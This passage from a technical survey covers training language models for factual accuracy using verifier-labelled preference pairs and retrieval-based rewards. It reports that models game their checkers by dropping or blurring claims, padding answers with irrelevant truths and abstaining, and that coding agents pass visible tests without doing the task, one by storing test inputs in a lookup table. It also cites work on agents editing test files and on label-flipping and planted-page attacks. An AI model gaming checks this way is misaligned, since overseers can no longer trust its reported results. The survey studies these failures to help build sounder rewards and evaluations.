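Huang points out that when a question takes several searches, an early mistaken link can lead the later searches towards a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

Huang also suggests separating these failures by giving the verifier a passage already known to be correct. If it then reaches the correct verdict, the error came from the search, but if the verdict is still wrong, the verifier misread the evidence. Giving it a plausible but false passage tests how easily false search results mislead it.

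### An audit of cardiology answers

Evaluations of systems that check and rewrite answers usually treat the verifier's verdicts as correct. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked such verdicts by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They did not train a model on the corrections, so the audit measures the quality of the corrections but not their effect as training data.

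GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory about four European cardiology guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any refuted claims, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried four retrieval set-ups: large passages, small passages, small passages from the relevant guideline only, and small passages from the relevant section only. They ran each set-up three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

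In the first round of checking, the verifier flagged 606 claims as false.

| Result of the audit | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real error: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| Source difference: another source supports the claim and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

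Precision, the share of flagged claims that were real errors, ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four set-ups. A developer who wants answers to follow the edition in the database might count version mismatches as errors too. That would raise overall precision from 47% to 53%, but nearly half the flags would still be wrong.

The 284 real errors were instances of 59 distinct ones. About two-thirds of these involved a wrong numerical threshold or a recommendation that was too strong or too weak, and such small differences are hard to judge from a few short passages. Only six involved citing the guideline for something it didn't contain.

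Recall is the share of real errors that the verifier catches. A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These figures are too high because they leave out errors that no run caught. On the other hand, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so a run may have "missed" some errors because its answer didn't contain them.

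A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims, without seeing the models' verdicts, to estimate how many errors the system had missed. Five were wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline says 170. The sample included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 missed errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Since the system caught 284 errors, this would mean it caught about 39% of all errors, with a range of 23% to 75% based on the confidence interval.

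### Why half of the flags can be wrong

A verifier can be right about nearly every true claim and still have low precision, because true claims greatly outnumber false ones. Let $p$ be the share of claims that are false, $s$ the share of false claims that the verifier catches, and $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 5% of claims are false, and the verifier flags 40% of those and 2% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it correctly flags 20 of the 50 false ones and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 true ones. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is $20/39$, or about 51%.

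These round numbers are close to the audit's. The estimates above imply that about 4.9% of the accepted and flagged claims were false, and that the verifier flagged about 2.3% of the rest.

The same verifier becomes less precise as the drafts improve. Its precision is 95% if half the claims in a draft are false, but only 17% if 1% are. More than half of the claims in Llama-2-7B-chat's biographies were unsupported before training, so Kang and colleagues probably had fewer false flags in their experiments with EVER than a developer correcting a 2026 model would.

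In the example with 5% false claims, halving the rate of false flags from 2% to 1% raises precision to 68%. Doubling the share of errors caught, from 40% to 80%, raises precision by the same amount.

### What false flags do to preference pairs

When the verifier flags a true claim, the reviser may restate it correctly, weaken it or make it false. Masimov and colleagues traced what happened to each distinct claim.

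| Result of rewriting | Real errors | Verifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weaker or narrower claim | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Claim kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

Preference pairs made from these rewrites would put 15 true statements in rejected answers and their false replacements in the chosen ones. Another 17 pairs would teach the model to be vaguer about something it had right. Among the claims that rewriting changed from false to true (38) or from true to false (15), 28% would have reversed labels. The share was about a quarter for the programs that CRITIC rewrote.

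Correction has lowered accuracy in other tests too. *FactCorrector* compared several correction methods on long answers and found that CRITIC reduced the share of correct claims for one of four models, GPT-OSS.

Missed errors do less damage than false flags to a rewritten pair, because the same false statement appears in both answers and the label doesn't directly favour it. Developers making pairs should therefore accept some missed errors in exchange for fewer false flags.

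The corrections may still be useful to someone who only wants better answers. After rewriting, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error that the verifier still refuted. These answers contained 49 such errors, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them (35%). Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers. The number of claims fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49.

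The 1.7% also leaves out false claims that the verifier accepted. At the estimated miss rate, there would be about one of these for every four answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, but a share $r$ of the labels are reversed at random. For a reward margin $m$ between the better and the worse answer, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

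$$-(1-r)\log\sigma(m) - r\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-r$, which gives

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-r}{r}$$

With no reversed labels, the ideal margin is infinite. It falls to 2.94 when 5% are reversed, 1.10 when 25% are, and 0 when half are. Below 50%, the model still learns to prefer the better answer, but less strongly as more labels are reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that when a fraction $r$ of labels is reversed, a loss designed for such noise needs roughly $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many pairs to do as well as DPO on clean labels, or about 1.2 times as many at 5% and four times as many at 25%.

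Systematic errors can reverse what the model learns about a whole class of facts. Suppose the search tool uses an old guideline, and the 5% of labels that concern thresholds changed since then are all wrong. The model learns to prefer the old values because these errors, unlike random ones, follow a pattern it can pick up. As with a biased AI judge, more labels from the same source don't help.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning experiments, finds that random verifier errors mostly delay learning, while false approvals that a model can exploit cause learning to stall or collapse. Random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". When it did so every time, training collapsed. When it did so 80% of the time, training was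 much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the error and learned almost normally.

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the model can't keep trying new answers until the verifier wrongly accepts one. It can still learn a pattern of errors already in the labels.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Software tests also produce systematic errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark built from real bug reports and their fixes. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. The audit covered the 138 of its 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these.

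They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One test imported the function `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other issues.

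OpenAI audited the problems that o3 found hardest, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

A developer using such tests to make ranked pairs could label a correct program as rejected. If the developer instead had a model revise the program after telling it that `get_annotation` is missing, the model could add a function with that name and pass. The pair would then reward guessing the name the test's author chose.

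Tests can also accept wrong programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* is a later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, in which engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. When a test passes a wrong draft, a correction system gets no signal to rewrite it, and a ranking system may mark it as chosen.

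Developers use these two benchmarks mainly to evaluate models, so the rates don't directly measure the quality of training data. Tests written by a language model, like those GPT-4o wrote for Wu and colleagues' repaired programs, may have more or fewer flaws.

### Copied, planted and machine-written web pages

A search tool can find several pages that agree because they all copied the same mistake. If three websites reprint an article that gives the wrong birth year for Lind, a verifier that counts pages will treat one error as three confirmations. Huang warns that when a model generates the same statement repeatedly, the repetitions may also all come from one memorised error.

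Machine-written pages can make verification circular. If a model invents a birth year in a biography of Lind and someone publishes it, a search engine may later return that page to the verifier as seemingly independent evidence for the same year.

Someone can also plant a false page. This is easiest for obscure subjects, because few other pages would contradict the false one. A single page could affect every preference pair about its subject, and the resulting errors would all favor the same false claim. None of the studies described here measures how often planted or machine-written pages affect preference pairs.

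Labelling each passage with its source helps a model notice such problems only a little, and the model still has to know which sources to trust. Huang cites an experiment with a system called Astute RAG in which source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall.

### Repeated runs and second verifiers

Combining three runs roughly doubled recall in the cardiology audit, but accepting every flag from every run also includes the false ones. Across all runs and set-ups, the verifier flagged 160 distinct claims, and only 59 (37%) were real errors.

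Requiring agreement between retrieval set-ups works better for preference pairs. Of the claims flagged under all four set-ups, 56.4% were real errors, compared with 26.0% of those flagged under only one. Accepting a flag when at least three set-ups agreed gave a precision of 50.7% and kept 64.4% of the 59 errors. Combining runs may also help less when a developer checks a single fixed draft, if part of the gain in the audit came from new answers with new errors.

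A second verifier improved precision somewhat more. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims again, using the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the auditors had called correct. Keeping only the flags on which both models agreed would raise precision from 47% to 61% but lose 18% of the real errors.

That improvement is modest because the two models tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 disputed only 3.7% of a sample of claims that the first verifier had accepted, but it disputed 48% of the true claims that the first verifier had wrongly flagged. Both models read the same passages, so the second model couldn't make up for a failed search. Some of the 113 disputed labels may also be the auditors' mistakes, and Masimov and colleagues recommend re-examining them.

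Disagreement between the models was a useful sign of error, even when it didn't settle whether a claim was correct. The physician found errors in three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, but in only two of 89 claims on which the models agreed. Masimov and colleagues estimate that checking each claim's numbers and strength of recommendation against the evidence would have caught four of these five errors.

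### Dated and restricted sources

Limiting the search to the relevant guideline and section raised precision from 46.8% to 50.6% and the number of distinct errors caught from 42 to 47. Limiting it to the relevant guideline alone had almost no effect. With about 150 flagged claims per set-up, the four-point difference in precision could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew which section each question came from, which a developer correcting answers to ordinary users' questions wouldn't know.

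If every passage is marked with its edition and year, the verifier can distinguish a claim that follows an older guideline from a made-up one. The developer can then decide whether the pair should teach the newer rule or whether the question needs a date before either answer can be called right. The audit doesn't measure how much this would improve the labels.

### Dropping uncertain pairs and changing the loss

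When verifiers disagree, the simplest response is to discard the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds a similar rule into the loss by estimating the probability that each label is reversed. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no effect on training, and if the estimate is above 50%, the loss favours the answer marked as rejected.

Reversed labels are hard to identify from the label alone. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that when a label is equally likely to be right or reversed, even someone who knows the true reward margin $d$ between the two answers will misjudge the label with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This minimum is about 12% with a margin of 2, and 50% with no margin. Tool-made pairs have an advantage because the developer can also check the evidence.

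Other losses use a single estimate of the error rate for all pairs. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and $\ell'$ the loss with its two answers swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) use

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-r)\,\ell + r\,\ell', \qquad \ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell - r\,\ell'}{1-2r}$$

cDPO makes the model less confident in every label, and its updates stop pushing the answers apart once the margin reaches $\log((1-r)/r)$. rDPO subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels, so on average it equals the DPO loss on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed. Average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, the same as DPO achieved on clean labels.

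Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu compared these losses by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 20,000 general preference pairs. They also tested two losses that adjust each pair separately. PLC-DPO, an earlier method, mixes every pair with its reversed version in proportions that depend on the model's margin. Their own RW-DPO leaves most pairs alone and gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model contradicts. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each trained model's answers to those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels.

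| Loss | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | Not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | Not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO probably did worse than plain DPO because it adds artificial doubt to labels that are already noisy. With 10% of labels reversed and $r$ set to 10%, the model is in effect learning from labels that are 18% wrong, and the ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.52. The evidence on cDPO is mixed, though. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that both cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline on safety data as the share of reversed labels rose to 30%.

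PLC-DPO and RW-DPO performed very well despite wrong labels, but finding those labels was not the main reason. PLC-DPO's corrections were no more likely to fall on reversed pairs than random corrections would be. RW-DPO found only about 30% of the reversed pairs, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had correct labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed, so part of their advantage must come from something other than handling noise.

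These losses may be a poor fit for factual corrections. RW-DPO gives a label less weight when it conflicts strongly with the model's predictions. If a model assigns a high probability to Yo-Yo Ma having been born in Boston, a pair that prefers Paris may conflict with those predictions, and the loss would then give less weight to the correction the developer wanted the model to learn.

Noise-tolerant training methods protect less against systematic errors than against random ones. In simulations, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu compared labels reversed at random with labels reversed according to an irrelevant feature of the answers. They measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one, where zero is perfect. For DPO, the angle was 0.383 with random errors and 0.591 with systematic ones. RW-DPO, the best method on systematic errors, only reduced the angle to 0.566. With correct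 labels, it would have been 0.153. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which a leading noise-tolerant method sometimes did worse on systematic errors than a method with no protection.

Deliberately reversed labels need a different defence. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels and chooses those that will do the most damage. Removing suspicious pairs worked well against attacks on the most influential pairs, while a penalty on parameter size or similar regularisation helped against one kind of targeted attack. The paper's guarantees apply to a simplified class of models. Planting a web page that affects every pair about one person would be a similar attack, but the paper tested reversed labels rather than false evidence.

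### Human audits

People can find errors that the models share, but their judgements also vary. OpenAI reviewed suspicious tasks in its audit of SWE-bench Pro in two separate ways. Five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 tasks to be broken. AI agents also investigated the tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 to be broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say that the tests checked too little. In the cardiology audit, only one physician confirmed the real errors and reviewed the accepted claims, so the audit could not measure how often a second physician would have agreed.

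A developer can estimate how many labels are reversed by auditing a random sample of the dataset. If 28% of the labels in a sample of 200 pairs are reversed, the rate in the full set is probably within about six points of that. The developer can use the estimate to set $r$ in rDPO, or decide that the pairs aren't worth using. Finding systematic errors also requires separate counts for different kinds of claim and source, since a low overall rate can hide a group of thresholds that are all out of date.

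## How training on tool labels can reward the wrong behaviour

Even if the archive is right, the search finds the right page and the verifier reads it correctly, training can go wrong because the tool checks only part of what a user wants. A biography of Yo-Yo Ma should be accurate, but it should also cover the important parts of his life in useful detail.

### Fewer claims

If one biography makes ten claims, nine of them correct, and another makes three, all correct, their shares of correct claims are 0.9 and 1. Ranking the pair by that share would make the shorter biography the chosen response, although it contains six fewer correct facts.

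The same incentive applies to each new claim. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are right, adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being right raises the expected share only if

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1} > \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{S}{T}$$

When a biography is scored by the share of its claims that are correct, adding a claim to one that is 90% correct raises the expected score only if that claim is more than 90% likely to be true. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out claims it is only fairly sure of.

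Short answers also tend to be more accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes the errors in long answers mainly to models running out of facts they can state correctly.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where they retrained five published methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method, FAITH, learns from short reference answers, and the model trained with it wrote biographies averaging 0.6 claims. Its precision was the highest in the test, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but recall fell from 47.2% to 1.9%. Separate counts of right and wrong claims, like those Tian and colleagues gave for FactTune, make it easy to spot when precision rises while the model makes far fewer correct claims.

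### Vague, irrelevant and easily checked claims

A model can also keep its claims but make them vaguer, so they are easier to get right. A score based on the share of correct claims gives "born in the twentieth century" the same credit as "born in 1949", even when the model knows the year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) deliberately replaces details with more general statements when the model's confidence is below a threshold, which makes sense for a year the model doesn't know. *Core* (2024) points out that a model could also state obvious facts or repeat the safest ones.

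Claims can be specific and true but irrelevant. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both precision and detail.

The facts that count as correct also depend on what the tool can look up. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with each person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Training against Wikipedia alone would probably push a model towards facts found in encyclopedias and away from many other true ones.

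A checker that looks only for contradictions has a different bias. It would accept the claim that Ma learned his first piece in a single afternoon, because no page contradicts it. A model could then learn to prefer stories that nobody can check.

### Judgement and reasoning that no tool checks

If a user asks which of two recordings would suit a beginner, a search engine can confirm the recording dates but not whether the advice is good. A calculator can confirm the arithmetic in every step of a solution that adds where it should multiply. A reward based on these checks doesn't encourage good advice or the right choice of operation, and training can make both worse as a side effect.

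Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained models with a reward of 1 for answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentences and 0 for all others. On creative writing, which the reward did not measure, Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed competitor fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

### Code that passes tests without doing the task

The pens program from the earlier example would pass its test even if it contained only `return 550.80`. A developer making ranked pairs could then mark that program as chosen.

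*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far coding agents' test results overstate their work. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query. The overstatement is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

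Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a lookup table. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

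Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an agent that honestly tries and fails to connect the parts of a large program would produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains some of the gap. The cause hardly matters for preference data, because the program would pass the visible tests and be labelled as good either way.

Reading the code can reveal some of these shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by hard-coding answers or editing the test files. An AI judge was very good at detecting unambiguous cheating, and hidden tests added little. Hard-coded answers are visible in the code, but running the parts together may be the only way to find out that they don't work together.

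### A binary retrieval-augmented reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025) tries to make the reward harder to game by giving no partial credit. It uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, and computes the reward as follows.

1. Before training, the researchers search Google with a reference answer to each prompt and save up to ten web pages. They drop prompts with fewer than three.
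2. The model in training writes eight answers to the prompt.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from the saved pages.
4. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer beside the passages without splitting it into claims. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

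$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight biographies pass, each of the two gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each of the other six gets about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the prompt gives no signal about which to prefer.

The researchers score whole answers as pass or fail because a graded score can give partial credit for a change of style and can mark down a true answer when a search fails. Pass-or-fail rewards had also worked well in mathematics and coding. On short questions, "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer.

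The reward alone would make the model say very little, because adding a claim can never raise an answer's chance of passing, and declining to answer always passes. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be correct, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the answers useful.

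In the ideal solution from DPO's derivation, the probability of every passing answer rises by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. But short answers pass more often. Suppose half of a model's biographies are detailed and half are brief, and 10% of the detailed ones and 60% of the brief ones pass. With a very small $\beta$, failing answers almost disappear, and detailed biographies fall from 50% of the output to 14%.

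In one of the researchers' comparisons, a model trained with $\beta = 0.001$ earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value of $\beta$ probably depends on the model.

The main comparison used a graded reward from VeriScore, a 2024 method that extracts checkable claims and measures the share that evidence supports. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and the short ones respond to questions about rare facts and graduate-level science.

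| Training | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual sample | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general AI judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
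| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward was only slightly better than VeriScore on long answers, but it kept nearly all of the model's AlpacaEval score, which reflects overall helpfulness. With VeriScore as the reward, the model had learned to write claims that were true but general or irrelevant. Under the binary reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model removed were wrong.

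After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of questions about rare facts. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost its knowledge of these facts. Training also largely preserved its mathematics and coding scores.

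Converting VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 wasn't enough by itself, and the model still became less helpful. Having the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 also failed, because the model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles.

### How well the result holds up elsewhere

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with the binary and VeriScore rewards as baselines for their method. They measured F1@K on five sets of prompts.

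| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models, and the rewards did about equally well throughout. The choice of metric doesn't explain the missing gain, because dropping wrong claims while keeping correct ones, as the model did in the original experiment, raises both precision and F1. Qwen3-4B's F1 on biographies fell from 35.3 to 32.4 with the binary reward. Differences in the training set-up may be responsible, but the original gain clearly doesn't always occur.

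Wang and colleagues found that their stricter all-or-nothing reward removed useful content too. For each question, they wrote a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Qwen3-4B's average coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fell from 0.36 to 0.16. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that they had to penalise very short ones.

The Qwen figure probably exaggerates the harm. About 70% of the fall in coverage comes from one of the four tests, biographies written without documents. Coverage on that test dropped from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, even one based on coverage alone. Without that test, Qwen's coverage falls only from 0.48 to 0.43, while the DeepSeek model's still falls from 0.47 to 0.29.

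Their reward penalises unsupported sentences, whereas the binary retrieval-augmented reward penalises only contradictions. Their stricter rule gives a model more reason to drop true statements that the evidence doesn't mention, which may explain part of the difference.

### Rewards that include detail and relevance

One response is to pay for the missing qualities directly. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has three parts:

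$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's}]$$

Even the first part somewhat favours longer answers, because adding 1 to the denominator lowers a short answer's score more. The table shows several scores for the two biographies from the start of the section.

| Score | Nine right out of ten | Three right out of three |
|---|---|---|
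| Share of claims that are right | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 |
| $S/(T+1)$ | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| $S/(T+1) + 0.1\log(1+S)$ | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| F1@10 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
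|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance, μ = 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision improved both precision and the number of correct claims, but it made the answers worse because the model filled them with general truths that did little to answer the question. This version would have seemed the best to anyone who looked only at the claim counts.

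The relevance term largely fixed the problem here, but Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains. Their version, trained for a tenth as long with a small set of added weights, raised biography precision only from 35.8% to 36.9%. They show that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so padding can raise a model's score. Such claims appeared in 36% of their model's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote full answers, so their experiment doesn't show that training increased padding.

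Other recent rewards limit padding more directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* adds a general quality score and a length penalty, though length penalties don't discourage omissions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises details that go beyond what a question needs.

Wang and colleagues use their checklists as part of the reward, so the model is rewarded for including the facts a question calls for. Half of the reward is for a fully supported answer, 40% for coverage and 10% for relevance. With this reward, 27.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported, up from 21.4%, and coverage rose from 0.46 to 0.50. Rewarding coverage alone raised it to 0.55 but cut the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%.

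### Fixed pairs and online training

In these reinforcement learning experiments, the model receives scores for new answers throughout training, so it can keep finding gaps in the checker. A fixed set of rewritten pairs prevents that. The developer can also inspect all the pairs before training and remove those in which the reviser only deleted a claim.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used VeriScore both to rank DPO pairs and as an online reward. Online training cut wrong claims in long answers by 21.3 points, compared with 8.5 for DPO. But it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 for DPO. The model learned more from the checker online, including more about how to exploit it. With Qwen3-4B, helpfulness fell only slightly with either method.

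Training on fixed preference pairs can still teach a model the wrong behaviour. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* chose DPO pairs by precision and required the two answers in each pair to have similar lengths. Precision reached 67.8%, nearly the same as with the paper's final online method, but the win rate was only 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the online method. Online training with precision as the only reward reached a win rate of 43.5%, so about two-thirds of the difference came from adding the relevance term to the reward, not from training online.

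Rewritten pairs offer more control than ranked ones because the developer decides what the reviser may remove. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) builds its training examples by removing only as much uncertain content as needed to reach a requested level of accuracy. At the strictest level, 23.6% of the trained model's answers contained only verified facts, while none of the baselines' answers did. The researchers used these examples for fine-tuning, not DPO, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from pairing each shortened answer with its draft.

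### When the same checker builds the data and grades the result

Suppose a developer makes preference pairs with a checker that accepts any true statement, relevant or not. The trained model learns to add irrelevant facts, such as general facts about cellos, and then scores higher when the same checker evaluates it. This circular evaluation hides the problem even though every verdict is correct, because the checker ignores relevance in both training and testing. If the checker also makes mistakes, learning them raises the model's score too.

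Researchers often use the same tool to label training data and to evaluate the trained model. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to label the reasoning behind their training data and to evaluate the trained models. Wang and colleagues used one judging template for both labelling and evaluation. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the model that filtered claims against reference documents also graded the results. A second filter, based on the trained model's internal states, often did better than the grader's own filter, though it had also learned from the grader's labels.

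Using a different AI model in the checker for evaluation than for training helps only partly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* did this, but both versions of its checker extracted claims and searched Google for support. Neither assessed relevance, and only the separate win rate revealed the irrelevant facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* changed more of the procedure. It checked whole answers for contradictions during training, then evaluated whether evidence supported individual claims.

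### What a sound test would measure

A test of rewritten pairs needs a control in which the reviser deletes every refuted claim and replaces nothing. If training on real corrections works no better than training on these deletions, the model has probably learned to leave things out. Researchers should also compare both with training on ranked pairs made from the same prompts, and repeat each training run. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they could not tell how much the results vary between runs.

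The results for every version should include the average number of right and wrong claims per answer, with relevant claims counted separately. In Amatya and colleagues' test, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision on general questions by 11 to 15 points. Researchers should also state how they handle answers without claims, because FAITH's precision on those questions was 10.1% when such answers scored zero and 78.1% when they were excluded.

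An evaluation needs to report how often a model abstains, as well as its accuracy over all questions. On one set of short questions, Amatya and colleagues' version of FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only because the model declined to answer more often. Its share of correct answers over the whole set fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

The second checker should use different evidence as well as a different model. Switching from web search to Wikipedia articles lowered precision on biographies by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. It is also worth repeating the test with the same checker, because two runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

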